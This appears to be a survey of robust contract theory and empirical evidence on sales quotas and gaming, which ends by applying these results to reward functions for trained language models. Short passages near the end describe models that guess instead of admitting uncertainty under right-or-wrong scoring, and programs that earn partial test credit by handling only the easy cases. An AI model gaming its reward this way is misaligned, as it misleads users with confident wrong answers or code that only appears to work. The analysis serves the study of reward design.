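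If every agent has the same actions, the principal also learns what the agents cannot do. Suppose the first agent receives a 40% share and chooses to work, which is worth 18 to him. No available action can be worth more than 18 under that share, so if she repeats the contract, the next agent will work too, and her guarantee rises from 27 to 45.

Suppose instead that the first agent takes an unknown action that costs 5 and produces 58 on average. This action is worth 18.2 to him, and repeating the contract would guarantee the principal 34.8. She does better by raising the share to 44%, which makes work worth 21 to the next agent. Every other action is worth at most 18.2 at the old share, and the increase adds only 4% of the action's output to that value. An action can therefore be worth as much as work only if it produces at least 70 on average, so the principal is guaranteed 56% of 70, or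 39.2.

Liu proves that the principal loses nothing by using linear contracts throughout, though the result does not cover lotteries over contracts. If the principal starts with a nonlinear contract, the best next contract may be the same one or an adjusted version of it, because the agent's choice reveals most about how other agents would respond to that contract.

The chance to learn also changes the share of output that the principal offers the agent in the first period. Liu derives this share for two periods and one known action. If new actions can appear, the principal first offers more than Carroll's share, because a higher share makes it harder for valuable actions to stay hidden. If the actions are fixed, she first offers less than Carroll's share, because the option to repeat the contract is worth more when she keeps a larger part of output.

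### Uncertainty and best scheme

| What the principal knows | What she does not know or control | Best scheme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the agent's actions | Any other actions | Linear, with a share that gives the agent something to lose | Carroll |
| Every action's cost and average output | The probability of each output | Linear | Dütting and colleagues; Zuo |
| Average output with and without effort | Fair gambles and insurance | Linear, though others can tie | Diamond |
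| How effort affects output | Free gambles by a risk-neutral agent | Linear | Barron and colleagues |
| How effort affects output | Free gambles by a risk-averse agent | Utility linear or concave in output | Barron and colleagues |
| How effort affects output | Costly gambles by a risk-neutral agent | Pay that curves upward slightly | Barron and colleagues |
| The cost of effort, and the average and lower limit of a shock | The rest of the shock's distribution, including any upper limit | Nothing for low outputs, then a constant slope | Carroll and Meng |
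| One project open to an agent who can keep searching | The other projects | Debt-like, with no pay for low outputs | Durandard and colleagues |
| Some of a worker's actions, and that the supervisor knows no more | Any other actions | Sometimes nonlinear | Walton and Carroll |
| Some of the actions open to a team | Any other actions | Linear shares of joint output | Dai and Toikka |
| Some actions, and what earlier agents chose | Any other actions | Linear, if earlier contracts were linear | Liu |

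## Whether the worst case is the right standard and what it costs

The standard behind most of the results so far is the least a scheme can earn the principal. In the example where work costs 12 and produces 75 on average, a 40% share is best by that standard, but it earns her 18 less than a 16% share would if her list of the agent's actions is complete. Whether she should accept that loss to guard against actions that may not exist depends on how much weight the worst case deserves.

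### Why plan for the worst

Economists usually handle uncertainty with a Bayesian approach, which starts from a *prior*, the probabilities a person assigns to the possibilities before seeing any evidence. A landowner who has never thought of scattering untested seed cannot give it a probability. She could reserve some probability for "something else", but she would also have to decide what it costs and produces. Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected in 1987 that no traditional Bayesian model could explain the robustness of linear rules well, and Carroll offers his model as an answer.

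Carroll's principal still uses probabilities for the output of each action. Carroll argues that the risk in a given action depends on physical events, which may be familiar, while a set of possible actions is too abstract for her to assign probabilities to. He admits that the axioms behind worst-case reasoning do not by themselves explain why she should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

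A guarantee also requires little knowledge, since the principal needs only the average output and the cost of one action.

### Absurd worst cases and unused knowledge

One objection is that the worst case may be absurd, such as an agent who can produce 45 on average at no cost. Carroll replies that the model can include whatever minimum costs the principal knows. This rules out impossible actions, but far-fetched ones still count in full.

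Carroll also suggests a reading that does not require pessimism. People who write contracts may be unable to state or solve their problem exactly, so they settle for a scheme that does reasonably well across a range of approximate models. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. Satisficing is a more believable account of how people choose contracts, but it does not single out a 40% share. If the principal is satisfied with a guarantee of 25, any share from about 31% to 52% is acceptable.

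Some principals have evidence that Carroll's model leaves out, such as records of how agents responded to earlier contracts. Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, study a principal who knows the distribution of output that the agent chose under each of several past contracts, but not what those choices cost the agent or what else the agent could do. The contract with the highest worst-case profit is a mixture of the past contracts and one that gives the agent all the output. A principal with data on only one contract should keep it, even if it is a bonus scheme, so maximizing worst-case profit does not always lead to linear pay.

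### Ratios and regret

Worst-case profit does not help a principal choose a scheme if the principal knows too little. *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1977) considers a landlord and a sharecropper who can produce any output y at a cost of ay². Output does not depend on luck, but the landlord does not know a, which can be any positive number. As a grows, the sharecropper's output shrinks toward zero under any scheme, so every scheme has a worst-case profit of zero.

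Hurwicz and Shapiro instead use *regret*, a standard they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is usually the difference between what a person gets and what she could have got with full information, but Hurwicz and Shapiro use the ratio of the two, which suits a problem where the amounts at stake vary widely.

Under a share s, the sharecropper produces s/(2a) and the landlord keeps

s(1 − s)/(2a).

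This is highest at s = 1/2, whatever the value of a, and the landlord then gets 1/(8a). If she knew a, she could use a nonlinear scheme to get as close as she liked to the whole surplus of 1/(4a). For example, if a is 1/200, the half share gives her 25 out of a possible 50. The half share gives her exactly half of the possible amount from every sharecropper, and Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that any other scheme, even one with jumps and kinks, gives her less than half from some sharecropper.

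The case for a 50-50 split depends on the landlord knowing little. If she learns an upper or lower limit on a, some other scheme does at least as well against every remaining sharecropper and better against some. The same is true if she knows that costs rise with a power of output other than the square. With costs of ay³, for instance, a one-third share earns her about 9% more than a half share, whatever a is. But if she thinks costs might be quadratic or rise more steeply, only the half share again has the best worst-case ratio, under mild conditions on the cost function.

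Sylvain Chassang's later result also uses a ratio, for a similar reason. Carroll explains that the available surplus in Chassang's setting can be arbitrarily small, so Chassang measures profit as a fraction of it. Carroll can use profit itself because his principal knows at least one productive action. He suggests that expected profit may seem the more natural objective, but calls the choice a matter of taste.

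### How the standard changes the share

The running example shows how much this preference matters. Suppose that output cannot exceed 100 and that the agent may have two unknown actions. One is the costless gamble that sets Carroll's guarantee. The other produces 100 for certain and costs 12 + 25α, so under a share α the agent is indifferent between it and working. If it costs slightly more, the agent will not take it, and a surplus of about 88 − 25α is lost.

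Under a 40% share, the wasted action has a surplus of 78 and the principal gets 27. That is 35% of the surplus, or 51 less than all of it. The share that maximises the worst-case fraction is about 42.5%. The worst-case shortfall is 1 + 50α + 12/α, which is smallest at α = √(12/50), or about 49%. (Savage's regret would compare her profit with the most she could earn if fully informed, which may be less than the whole surplus.)

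Now suppose the principal has a prior. She expects the agent to have one unknown action, which costs nothing and whose average output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 75. The agent prefers it to working if it produces more than 75 − 12/α, so for shares of at least 16% her expected profit is

(1 − α)(75 − 0.96/α²).

The best share is then about 28%.

| Standard | Best share | Principal's expected payoff if the agent has only the known actions | Guarantee |
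|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, assuming the list is complete | 16% | 63 | 0 |
| Expected profit under the prior | 28% | 54 | 23.1 |
| Worst-case profit | 40% | 45 | 27 |
| Worst-case fraction of the surplus | 42.5% | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| Worst-case shortfall from the surplus | 49% | 38.3 | 25.8 |

Larger shares do better under the last two standards because both treat passing up a very productive action as a loss, and a larger share makes the agent less likely to do so. As the share rises from 28% to 49%, the guarantee barely changes, but the payoff when the list is complete falls by almost a third. The case for a substantial share is therefore much stronger than the case for exactly 40%. A principal who considers the worst case unlikely could offer 28% instead of 40%, which would lower her guarantee by about 4 but raise her payoff by 9 if the agent has no unknown actions.

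The prior in this example only ranks the shares. If the principal could also put probabilities on how the unknown action's output is distributed, some nonlinear contract might do better than any linear one. *Distributionally Robust Principal Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts* (Zhang, 2023) sets up a problem that includes common worst-case and Bayesian models as special cases, and gives a way to bound how far a family of contracts, such as affine contracts, falls short of the best contract.

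### The cost of linear pay when the principal knows the model

Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify picking the best linear contract for a principal who knows every action the agent can take. That practice needs a different justification, such as a bound on how much she loses by using a linear contract.

Dütting and colleagues supplied such limits in their 2018 paper. In one example of how the loss arises, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, she is left with 5/3. A linear contract also rewards the agent for producing 1, so it has to pay a two-thirds share to motivate the costlier action. That leaves the principal with only 1, the same as if she had paid nothing.

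With more actions, the same problem can recur at every step. In the worst case that Dütting and colleagues construct, each action produces 1/ε times as much as the one before, where ε is small. The surplus from action i is only i − ε(i − 1), and cost takes up the rest of the output. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Output (certain) | Cost to agent | Surplus | Share needed | Principal's payoff from that share |
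|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

Every linear contract leaves the principal with at most 1. But output reveals the action, so she could pay 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and keep 3.7. As ε shrinks, this advantage approaches a factor of four, and with n actions it approaches a factor of n.

The loss is never greater than that. As the agent's share rises from zero, the agent switches to more productive actions. At each switch, the agent is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the whole increase in surplus goes to the principal. That increase is at most her total payoff at that share, which is at most her payoff from the best linear contract. With n actions, the largest surplus is the sum of at most n such increases, so it is at most n times that payoff. No contract can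 give her more than the largest surplus, so the best linear contract gives her at least 1/n of what the best contract of any kind would.

Dütting and colleagues also show that if the highest average output is H times the lowest, the loss factor grows at most in proportion to log H. For example, if all average outputs lie between 1 and 8, the factor is at most 6, however many actions there are. A similar limit applies to the range of costs. A large loss therefore requires many actions, a wide range of outputs and a wide range of costs in the same problem. Having few possible outcomes does not limit the loss, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

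These limits are reassuring about extreme cases, though a factor of 2 or 3 would still matter to most employers. Actual losses can be much smaller. The landowner's best linear contract earned 3 out of a possible 3.5, while the limit for three actions allows earnings as low as 1.17. Large losses also don't always result from linearity itself. Dütting and colleagues find cases with n actions in which the optimal contract earns n − 1 times as much as any contract, linear or not, whose pay never falls as output rises.

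### A prior over the agent's costs

The construction with 1,000 units of output works only if the principal knows the agent's costs precisely. If the true cost were 1% higher, the agent would refuse to produce 1,000 for 996.3, and the output would no longer be worth the cost of producing it. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, ask whether linear contracts do better when costs are uncertain. Their principal knows every action, how much effort it takes and how likely it is to produce each output. She has only a prior over c, the agent's cost per unit of effort.

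The argument compares agents with different costs. Under a share α, an agent with cost αc makes the same choice as an agent with cost c who keeps all the output, because the first agent's payoff from any action is α times the second's. Low-cost agents on a share therefore produce at least as much as higher-cost agents would if they kept everything. The principal keeps 1 − α of that output, so she earns a good part of the surplus that higher-cost agents could create.

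This helps only if higher-cost agents account for enough of the total surplus. Suppose a fraction q of agents have costs at or below some level, and agents with costs more than 1/α times that level account for a fraction η of the total surplus. A principal who offers agents a share α then earns at least (1 − α)ηq of the total surplus. If α = q = 1/2 and η = 1/4, this is 1/16.

Alon and colleagues get stronger results for particular priors. If costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some linear contract earns at least a quarter of the surplus. They caution against taking such numbers too literally. The more important result is that the fraction does not shrink as the number of actions grows.

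A linear contract is exactly optimal when costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which the agent is not worth motivating. To get one more unit of effort from an agent with cost c, the principal has to pay c and also pay more to every agent with lower costs, which comes to 2c in total. An agent who receives half the output compares that half with c, which is equivalent to comparing all the output with 2c, so the agent chooses what the principal wants. The best share is one half, as it was for Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord, but here the principal is maximising expected profit under a prior.

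Linear pay can do badly even when costs are widely spread. Alon and colleagues describe a case in which c is spread evenly over a wide range starting at 1, but only agents with costs very close to 1 can produce any surplus. The principal then effectively knows the cost of every agent who matters, and the loss from linear pay again grows with the number of actions. Alon and colleagues also report that when agents differ in how likely their actions are to succeed, as well as in cost, linear contracts can lose a factor that grows with the number of types of agent, even if each has only two actions. So a Bayesian principal has good reason to use a linear contract when she is unsure how costly effort is, but not under every kind of uncertainty.

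## Whether agents exploit targets and thresholds in practice

Schemes that beat linear pay in theory often contain jumps or kinks, and there are several theoretical reasons to expect agents to exploit them. Employers still use such schemes. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1998 survey in which 95% of Fortune 500 companies had a sales plan with a *quota*, a level of sales at which extra pay begins. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) cites the same survey as finding that 24% of firms paid pure commission. By either figure, at least three quarters of firms had a quota. Either these firms are making a common mistake, or thresholds bring in enough extra effort to outweigh the losses from gaming.

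### What agents do near a threshold

Executive bonus plans often pay nothing until earnings reach a minimum and nothing extra above a maximum. Managers have some control over reported earnings through *accruals*, the accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. Suppose a plan pays 1% of earnings between $50 million and $100 million, and this year's earnings are $40 million. The manager gets no bonus this year either way, so they lose nothing by reporting only $30 million and moving the other $10 million to next year, when it may add to their bonus.

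*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) was an early test of whether managers behave this way. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026), Healy found that chief executives used accruals to lower reported earnings when earnings were below the bonus scheme's minimum or above its maximum. But in 1995, Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of these findings, and Gaver and colleagues found that managers smoothed earnings instead of making a bad year look worse. One possible reason for the conflict is that chief executives can also lose their jobs for missing an earnings goal, so those below the minimum may have a motive to report higher earnings.

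Paul Oyer's 1998 study looked for similar behaviour in sales. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of pay plans, which often follow the fiscal year, from seasonal effects. According to Steenburgh's summary of the study, firms' revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of the fiscal year and dip in the first quarter of the next.

This pattern has two possible explanations. If a firm sells 110 units in one quarter and 90 in the next, salespeople may have pulled 10 sales forward from the second quarter to meet a quota, or they may have worked harder before the deadline and rested afterwards. Oyer concluded that the harm from manipulated timing outweighed the benefit of quotas. Steenburgh, who had records for individual salespeople, reached the opposite conclusion in 2008. Chung and colleagues report that extra effort mattered more than manipulated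 timing in those records, and that totaling the same data by firm might have suggested otherwise.

A firm may lose little when an order moves by a few weeks, but it permanently loses the revenue from any discount used to move it. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of business software whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales. Suppose such a scheme pays 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two $1 million deals earn the salesperson $100,000 if they close in different quarters and $150,000 if they close in the same one. If the second customer signs early in return for a 10% discount, the salesperson still earns $140,000. The vendor loses $100,000 in revenue and pays $40,000 more in commission than if the deals had closed in different quarters.

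Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their own pay. This mispricing cost the vendor an estimated 6% to 8% of its revenue.

Thresholds can distort management decisions too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales pay records from 244 firms to study managers who had quotas of their own. A manager close to meeting a quota has a personal reason to keep poor performers and to lower their quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

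Larkin's and Benson's estimates are of what gaming costs, and they do not show how hard the same people would have worked under a different scheme. Firms that changed their schemes provide better evidence on that.

### Firms that changed their schemes

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied a large American contact lens manufacturer whose old plan paid salespeople a salary and a commission on quarterly sales between a quota and a ceiling (Daljord, Misra and Nair 2015, *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*). The quota gave salespeople reason to put off sales or effort until the next quarter (Rigoglioso 2011).

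Misra and Nair built a mathematical model of each salesperson's behaviour and used it to predict sales under other plans. They helped the firm design a new plan, which it introduced at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. Demand for lenses varies little with the seasons, which makes sales before and after the change easier to compare. The 2009 recession would, if anything, have made the gain look smaller.

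It is harder to say which change produced the gain. Rigoglioso describes the new plan as having no quotas, while Chicago Booth describes it as one that "focused less on quotas" and adds that the firm modified the original proposal. Chung and colleagues blame the old plan's poor results on two features, both of which a firm could remove while keeping a quota. The ceiling removed the best salespeople's reason to keep selling, and the firm raised quotas after good results, so hard work in one quarter made the next quarter's target more difficult to reach.

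Kishore and colleagues studied a change that better isolates the shape of pay. They persuaded a large pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to replace a quarterly bonus with a commission in all 458 of its sales territories in October 2008. The old plan paid groups that met their quota a bonus of about 2.5% of it. The new plan paid 8.33% of any sales above 70% of what the old quota would have been. The two plans paid the same when sales exactly equaled the old quota, as the table shows for a territory with an old quota of 100.

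| Quarterly sales | Pay under the bonus plan | Pay under the commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 4.17 |

Neither plan is linear. The new one pays nothing for low sales and a constant share above a threshold, much like the best contract in Carroll and Meng's model. The study therefore compares a plan that has a jump in pay with one that has a kink.

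Average quarterly sales per person were 10% higher after the switch. Kishore and colleagues estimate that the new plan raised them by 24%, after adjusting for the territory, the month, the quota and the number of salespeople. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate more than doubles without the adjustment for quotas. The market was also growing and all the territories switched at once, so there is no comparison group to show what sales would have been under the old plan.

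The pattern of gains supports the idea that incentives caused them. The increase was about 42% in the least productive territories (the 10th percentile) but only 15% at the 75th percentile. Under the bonus plan, only 14% of salespeople met their quota, so many of the weaker ones had little reason to try. Under the commission plan, 60% reached the lower threshold. Incentive pay more than doubled but was only about 1% of sales, and average sales minus incentive pay rose by about 20%.

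Kishore and colleagues also looked for signs that people had moved orders between quarters. A fall in sales in the last month of a quarter might only mean that they had stopped working hard, but a fall followed by an unusually good month suggests that they had delayed orders.

Under the bonus plan, groups that had met the quota before the last month sold about a third less than usual in that month and about a third more in the next. Groups far from the quota sold 27% less in the last month and 18% more in the next, so they seem to have both delayed orders and reduced effort. Under the commission plan, groups that had passed the threshold sold about a third more in the last month, with no dip afterwards. Groups far below the threshold still sold less, with no clear rebound.

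Under the commission plan, salespeople visited doctors less, a drawback that the sales figures may not fully reflect. Pharmacies place orders, while doctors' prescriptions affect demand later. After the switch, doctor visits fell from about 10 to 8 a day, while pharmacy visits rose from about 5 to 7. Under the old plan, groups increased their doctor visits from 8 to 13 a day after meeting the quota, because more sales would have earned them nothing. When pay stops rising with sales, agents can therefore spend time on useful work that the scheme does not reward.

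### Thresholds that increased effort

Chung and colleagues give an example of how a bonus can raise effort for less money than a higher commission. Suppose a salesperson produces one unit of sales per unit of effort, and effort e has a personal cost of e². A commission of 10 per unit leads to an effort of 5 and costs the firm 50. If the firm adds a bonus of 30 for selling 10 units, the salesperson raises effort to 10, because the payoff there is 30, compared with 25 at an effort of 5. The firm then pays 130 for 10 units. To get the same effort from commission alone, it would have to pay 20 per unit, or 200 in total.

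The bonus raises effort only if the target is within reach. In a version of the example where effort costs 2e², a salesperson starting from zero exerts an effort of 2.5 and ignores the target. One who has already sold 5 units exerts an effort of 5 to reach it, and one who has sold 7 needs to exert only 3.

The firm they studied sells durable office products, and their data cover 348 of its salespeople from 1999 to 2001. Its plan combined several kinds of incentive:

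- a salary, which averaged $3,585 a month
- a commission of 1.5% on all sales
- a bonus of $1,500 for meeting the quota in each of the first three quarters
- a bonus of $4,000 for meeting the annual quota
- a further commission of 3% on sales above the annual quota

Salespeople met the annual quota about half the time. Those far behind late in the year tended to give up. In December, salespeople below about 70% of their annual quota generally sold less than the firm's internal target for the month. But those near the quota did not slow down much, because sales above it earned a higher commission. The firm also based each year's quotas on the results of a whole group, so a good year did little to raise a salesperson's own target.

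Chung and colleagues found little evidence that salespeople moved orders between quarters. Their position at the end of one quarter did not predict their sales at the start of the next, as it should have if they had been saving orders after meeting a quota or bringing them forward to reach one. The firm's managers said that they watched closely for such behaviour. Kishore and colleagues point out that office equipment orders are also harder to move than a pharmacy's small drug orders, because equipment orders are large, take a long time to negotiate and may involve bank credit.

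The comparison with pure commission comes from a simulation, because no salesperson in the data switched to it. In the January 2013 draft, revenue was about 20.8% higher under the existing plan than under a pure commission at the same 1.5% rate. Most of that gap arose because the pure commission paid salespeople less. When the simulation raised the commission rate to keep total pay the same, revenue was only 4% higher under the existing plan. Chung and colleagues later revised both figures, but the published version of *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* still concludes that bonuses raised productivity among weak, average and strong performers.

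More recent evidence comes from shops where salespeople could hardly move sales from one month to another. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 menswear stores in China, where teams of two to seven people shared a monthly target equal to the store's sales in the same month a year earlier. Reaching the target earned each worker a bonus of about $19, or 3.5% of average monthly pay, and raised the commission rate to 1.5 times its basic level. The rate rose to 1.8 times the basic level at 130% of the target and to 2 times the basic level at 160%, with no further bonus at either threshold.

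In theory, few teams should finish just above or below a threshold where only the commission rate rises. A team willing to work hard enough to reach the higher rate should also want to earn it on more sales. Kuhn and Yu instead found 22% more teams finishing right at the first of these thresholds than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 30% more at the target itself, where the bonus was paid.

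They also compared the last day of the month, a team's final chance to reach a threshold, with other days. Average sales were higher on last days when a threshold was within reach. On those days, teams were also more likely than usual to finish just past it. This held for all three thresholds, though the evidence for the highest was weaker.

Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams used the thresholds as shared goals. Workers' pay slips labelled the four ranges of sales "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and the effect was stronger in larger teams, which have a greater need for a common goal. So a threshold can motivate people even without a jump in pay. The study does not show whether total sales were higher than under a constant commission rate, because no store had one.

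### Right-or-wrong scoring for trained models

A designer can also change the shape of a trained model's reward without changing the measure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.4 for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

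If a wrong answer instead scores −3, the same guess has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and guessing has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Both rules measure whether the answer is correct, but the first puts a floor under the reward for bad outcomes. As with limited liability, the floor makes gambles more attractive to the agent than to a user harmed by wrong answers.

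Programming tasks raise a similar choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit. If a program must pass all ten tests to earn any reward, improving it from three passes to eight earns nothing, just as extra sales earn nothing for a group that will still miss its quota. A reward of 0.1 per test rewards that improvement, but it also gives 0.8 to a program that handles only the eight easiest cases. These calculations don't show how strongly training responds to either rule.

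### When gaming costs more than the effort is worth

The cost of gaming depends on what agents can manipulate. An order delayed from June to July still brings in its full price, but the salespeople Larkin studied gave discounts. For a firm with revenue of $100 million, discounts on that scale would cost $6 million to $8 million. If the firm keeps a third of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods, its incentive scheme would have to add $18 million to $24 million in sales to make up for the discounts. A software vendor would need only about $6 million to $8 million in extra sales, because software costs almost nothing to copy, but even that exceeds the 4% gain in the early draft by Chung and colleagues.

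The gain in effort depends on how many agents the threshold motivates. The bonus did badly at the pharmaceutical company, where only 14% of salespeople met the quota, and those who did earned nothing for further sales. Salespeople at the office equipment firm met their annual quota about half the time, and the Chinese sales teams met their monthly target about as often. Both schemes paid a higher commission beyond that point. The comparison is only suggestive, because the firms' products and customers differ too, but it fits the example in which a bonus motivates only those who can reach it.

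How much gaming a scheme causes depends on more than its shape. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce) describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships that offered the same bonuses to all dealers but paid some, chosen at random, in advance. Those dealers had to return the money if they missed their targets. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million over four months, which the study links to stronger incentives for gaming.

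A threshold is most likely to lose money where agents can reach it by giving away something valuable, such as a discount, or where most agents are too far from it to try. It is more likely to pay for itself where results are hard to manipulate, many agents are within reach of the target, and those who pass it still have a reason to keep working.

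## Which results carry over to a reward function for a learned agent

An employer has to weigh the extra effort a scheme produces against what it costs in pay. The designer of a reward function doesn't have to pay the agent, because reward is only a number that training uses to adjust it. The best size of the share therefore changes completely, but most of the argument for a linear scheme still applies.

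### The contract model applied to training

The mapping below is close to one in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*.

| Contract model | Language model trained on a reward |
|---|---|
| Principal | Whoever chooses the reward function |
| Agent | The model |
| Action | A probability distribution over responses |
| Output | The value of the response to the user |
| Contract | The reward function |
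| Cost of an action | Any penalty in the training objective, such as one for departing from a reference model |

Risk-neutrality is easier to defend for a trained system than for a person. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses the usual definition of the best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, as the one with the highest expected total reward. Under this definition, only the average total reward matters.

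The agent's circumstances can still make it act as if it liked or disliked risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when a budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant earns 10 for satisfying a user, but loses 20 if the user is dissatisfied and 100 if very dissatisfied. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average reward of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time but otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average reward of 4.5.

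Now suppose only one round remains and the user will leave once a budget of 10 is gone. The assistant can then lose at most 10, so the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, which it picks. If more rounds remain, the same kind of agent may become too cautious, because running out of budget would also end its future rewards.

The budget in this example works like limited liability, but a reward function does not need a floor, since a designer can set a negative reward as easily as a positive one. In Carroll's model, the floor matters because it prevents the principal from selling the project to the agent. An AI designer has no reason to sell the project, because a reward equal to the whole output gives the agent the same incentive as a sale, and there is no money to recover.

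Adding a fixed amount to the reward once per task does not change the agent's choices, but adding it at every step does if the agent can decide when to finish. A bonus per step favours taking longer, and a penalty favours finishing early.

A learned agent's costs are whatever else the training objective subtracts, such as a charge for computing time. Language-model training commonly subtracts a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The model then maximises

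E[r] − β × KL,

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is never negative, so this cost satisfies Carroll's assumption that no action has a negative cost. The reference model's own behaviour costs nothing.

### When reward is free

Carroll does not consider rewards that cost the principal nothing, but his inequality gives a result for them in one step. Let the reward be αy, and let E₀ and c₀ be the average output and cost of a known action. Whatever action the agent chooses must be at least as good for it as the known one, so

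αE[y] − c ≥ αE₀ − c₀.

Since c is never negative, it follows that

E[y] ≥ E₀ − c₀/α.

The designer gets all the output, so this is also her guarantee. In the example where work produces 75 on average at a cost of 12, a reward of 0.4 per unit of output guarantees her 45. An employer who pays a 40% share is guaranteed the same output but keeps only 60% of it, or 27.

For the AI designer, α is a scale and can be greater than 1. A scale of 1 secures 63 and a scale of 4 secures 72. No reward function can secure more than 75, because the agent may have no better action available than work.

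The shape of the reward matters regardless of how large the reward is. The table compares three shapes that give the same reward for an output of 100.

| Reward function | Top reward 40 | Top reward 100 | Top reward 400 | Limit as the reward grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to output | 45 | 63 | 72 | 75 |
| Top reward for 100, nothing for 50 | 30 | 48 | 57 | 60 |
| Top reward for both 50 and 100 | 30 | 39 | 43.5 | 45 |

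Under the all-or-nothing reward in the second row, a free gamble with a 60% chance of producing 100 earns the agent as much as working does, before costs. The gamble produces only 60 on average because it never produces 50, which work does 30% of the time. Making the reward larger does not help, since it raises the expected reward from working and from the gamble equally. Under the third reward, the agent may settle for an output of 50 every time it succeeds. Work gives all three outputs a positive probability, so a linear reward is the only one whose guarantee approaches 75 as the reward grows.

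Several earlier results do not carry over because they depend on the cost of paying the agent. The formula √(c/E[y]) balances what the principal gives away against the danger of a weak incentive, and only the danger of a weak incentive remains when the reward costs nothing. Lotteries over shares, which let the principal sometimes keep more of the output, also no longer serve a purpose. Raising the scale never leads the agent to an action with lower average output, so a designer who pays nothing can use the highest scale every time.

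Free reward also helps against private benefits. If other parts of the training objective could make an unknown action worth up to B to the agent, the guarantee is

E₀ − (c₀ + B)/α.

When the private benefit is 63, no contract guarantees the paying principal anything, but a designer who loses nothing by giving reward is still guaranteed about 56 at a reward scale of 4.

Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as dividing the penalty by 4. So although the results above seem to favour the largest possible scale, a very large reward defeats a penalty that the designer may have included for a good reason, such as keeping a language model's answers coherent. If the objective contains no penalty, c₀ is zero, and in theory any positive scale secures the full 75.

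### Agents that fall short of the best response

The calculation assumes that the agent does at least as well, by its own objective, as it would with the known action. Training may not achieve this, so a solution that an expert could write is of no use as the known action if training would never find it. The reference model's own behaviour is a safer choice, since training usually starts there and no penalty applies to it. The calculation then guarantees only that rewarding the model in proportion to value will not make it worse on average than the model it started from.

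Suppose the agent's payoff may fall short of the best available by up to δ. The guarantee becomes

E₀ − (c₀ + δ)/α.

With δ = 8, the designer is guaranteed 25 units of output at a scale of 0.4 and 70 at a scale of 4. But the shortfall may grow with the reward. If training can fall short by up to 5% of the top reward, the designer loses up to 5 units of output at every scale, and is guaranteed 67 at a scale of 4.

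*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for a principal who pays the agent and knows all its possible actions. The agent may take any action whose payoff is within δ of its best, and the principal assumes it will take the one that is worst for her. An agent might respond this way because it cannot work out the best action or misreads the contract, or because the principal has misjudged what it can do.

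To protect herself, the principal can take the contract that would be best against a perfect agent and move each payment part of the way toward the value of the output. If output lies between 0 and 1, the best fraction to move in the worst case is √δ. Her loss is then at most

2√δ − δ.

If δ = 0.01, for example, she moves each payment 10% of the way and loses at most 0.19.

The principal loses profit in two ways. Moving the payments gives the agent a fraction √δ of the principal's profit. The agent may also still take a worse action, but only if it lowers the profit the principal would have made under the original contract by less than δ/√δ = √δ. A larger move would cost the principal more in payments but reduce the possible loss from worse actions. Carroll and Meng's refund of a small fraction of profit works the same way. An AI designer would avoid the first loss and so has less reason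 to keep the move small.

These results do not show that linear rewards are optimal. Bacchiocchi and colleagues point out that when δ is small, the problem is close to the textbook problem, where linear contracts are generally not the best. Imperfect optimisation by the agent is a reason to bring the reward closer to value, but the reason to make it fully linear is that the agent may have actions the designer doesn't know about.

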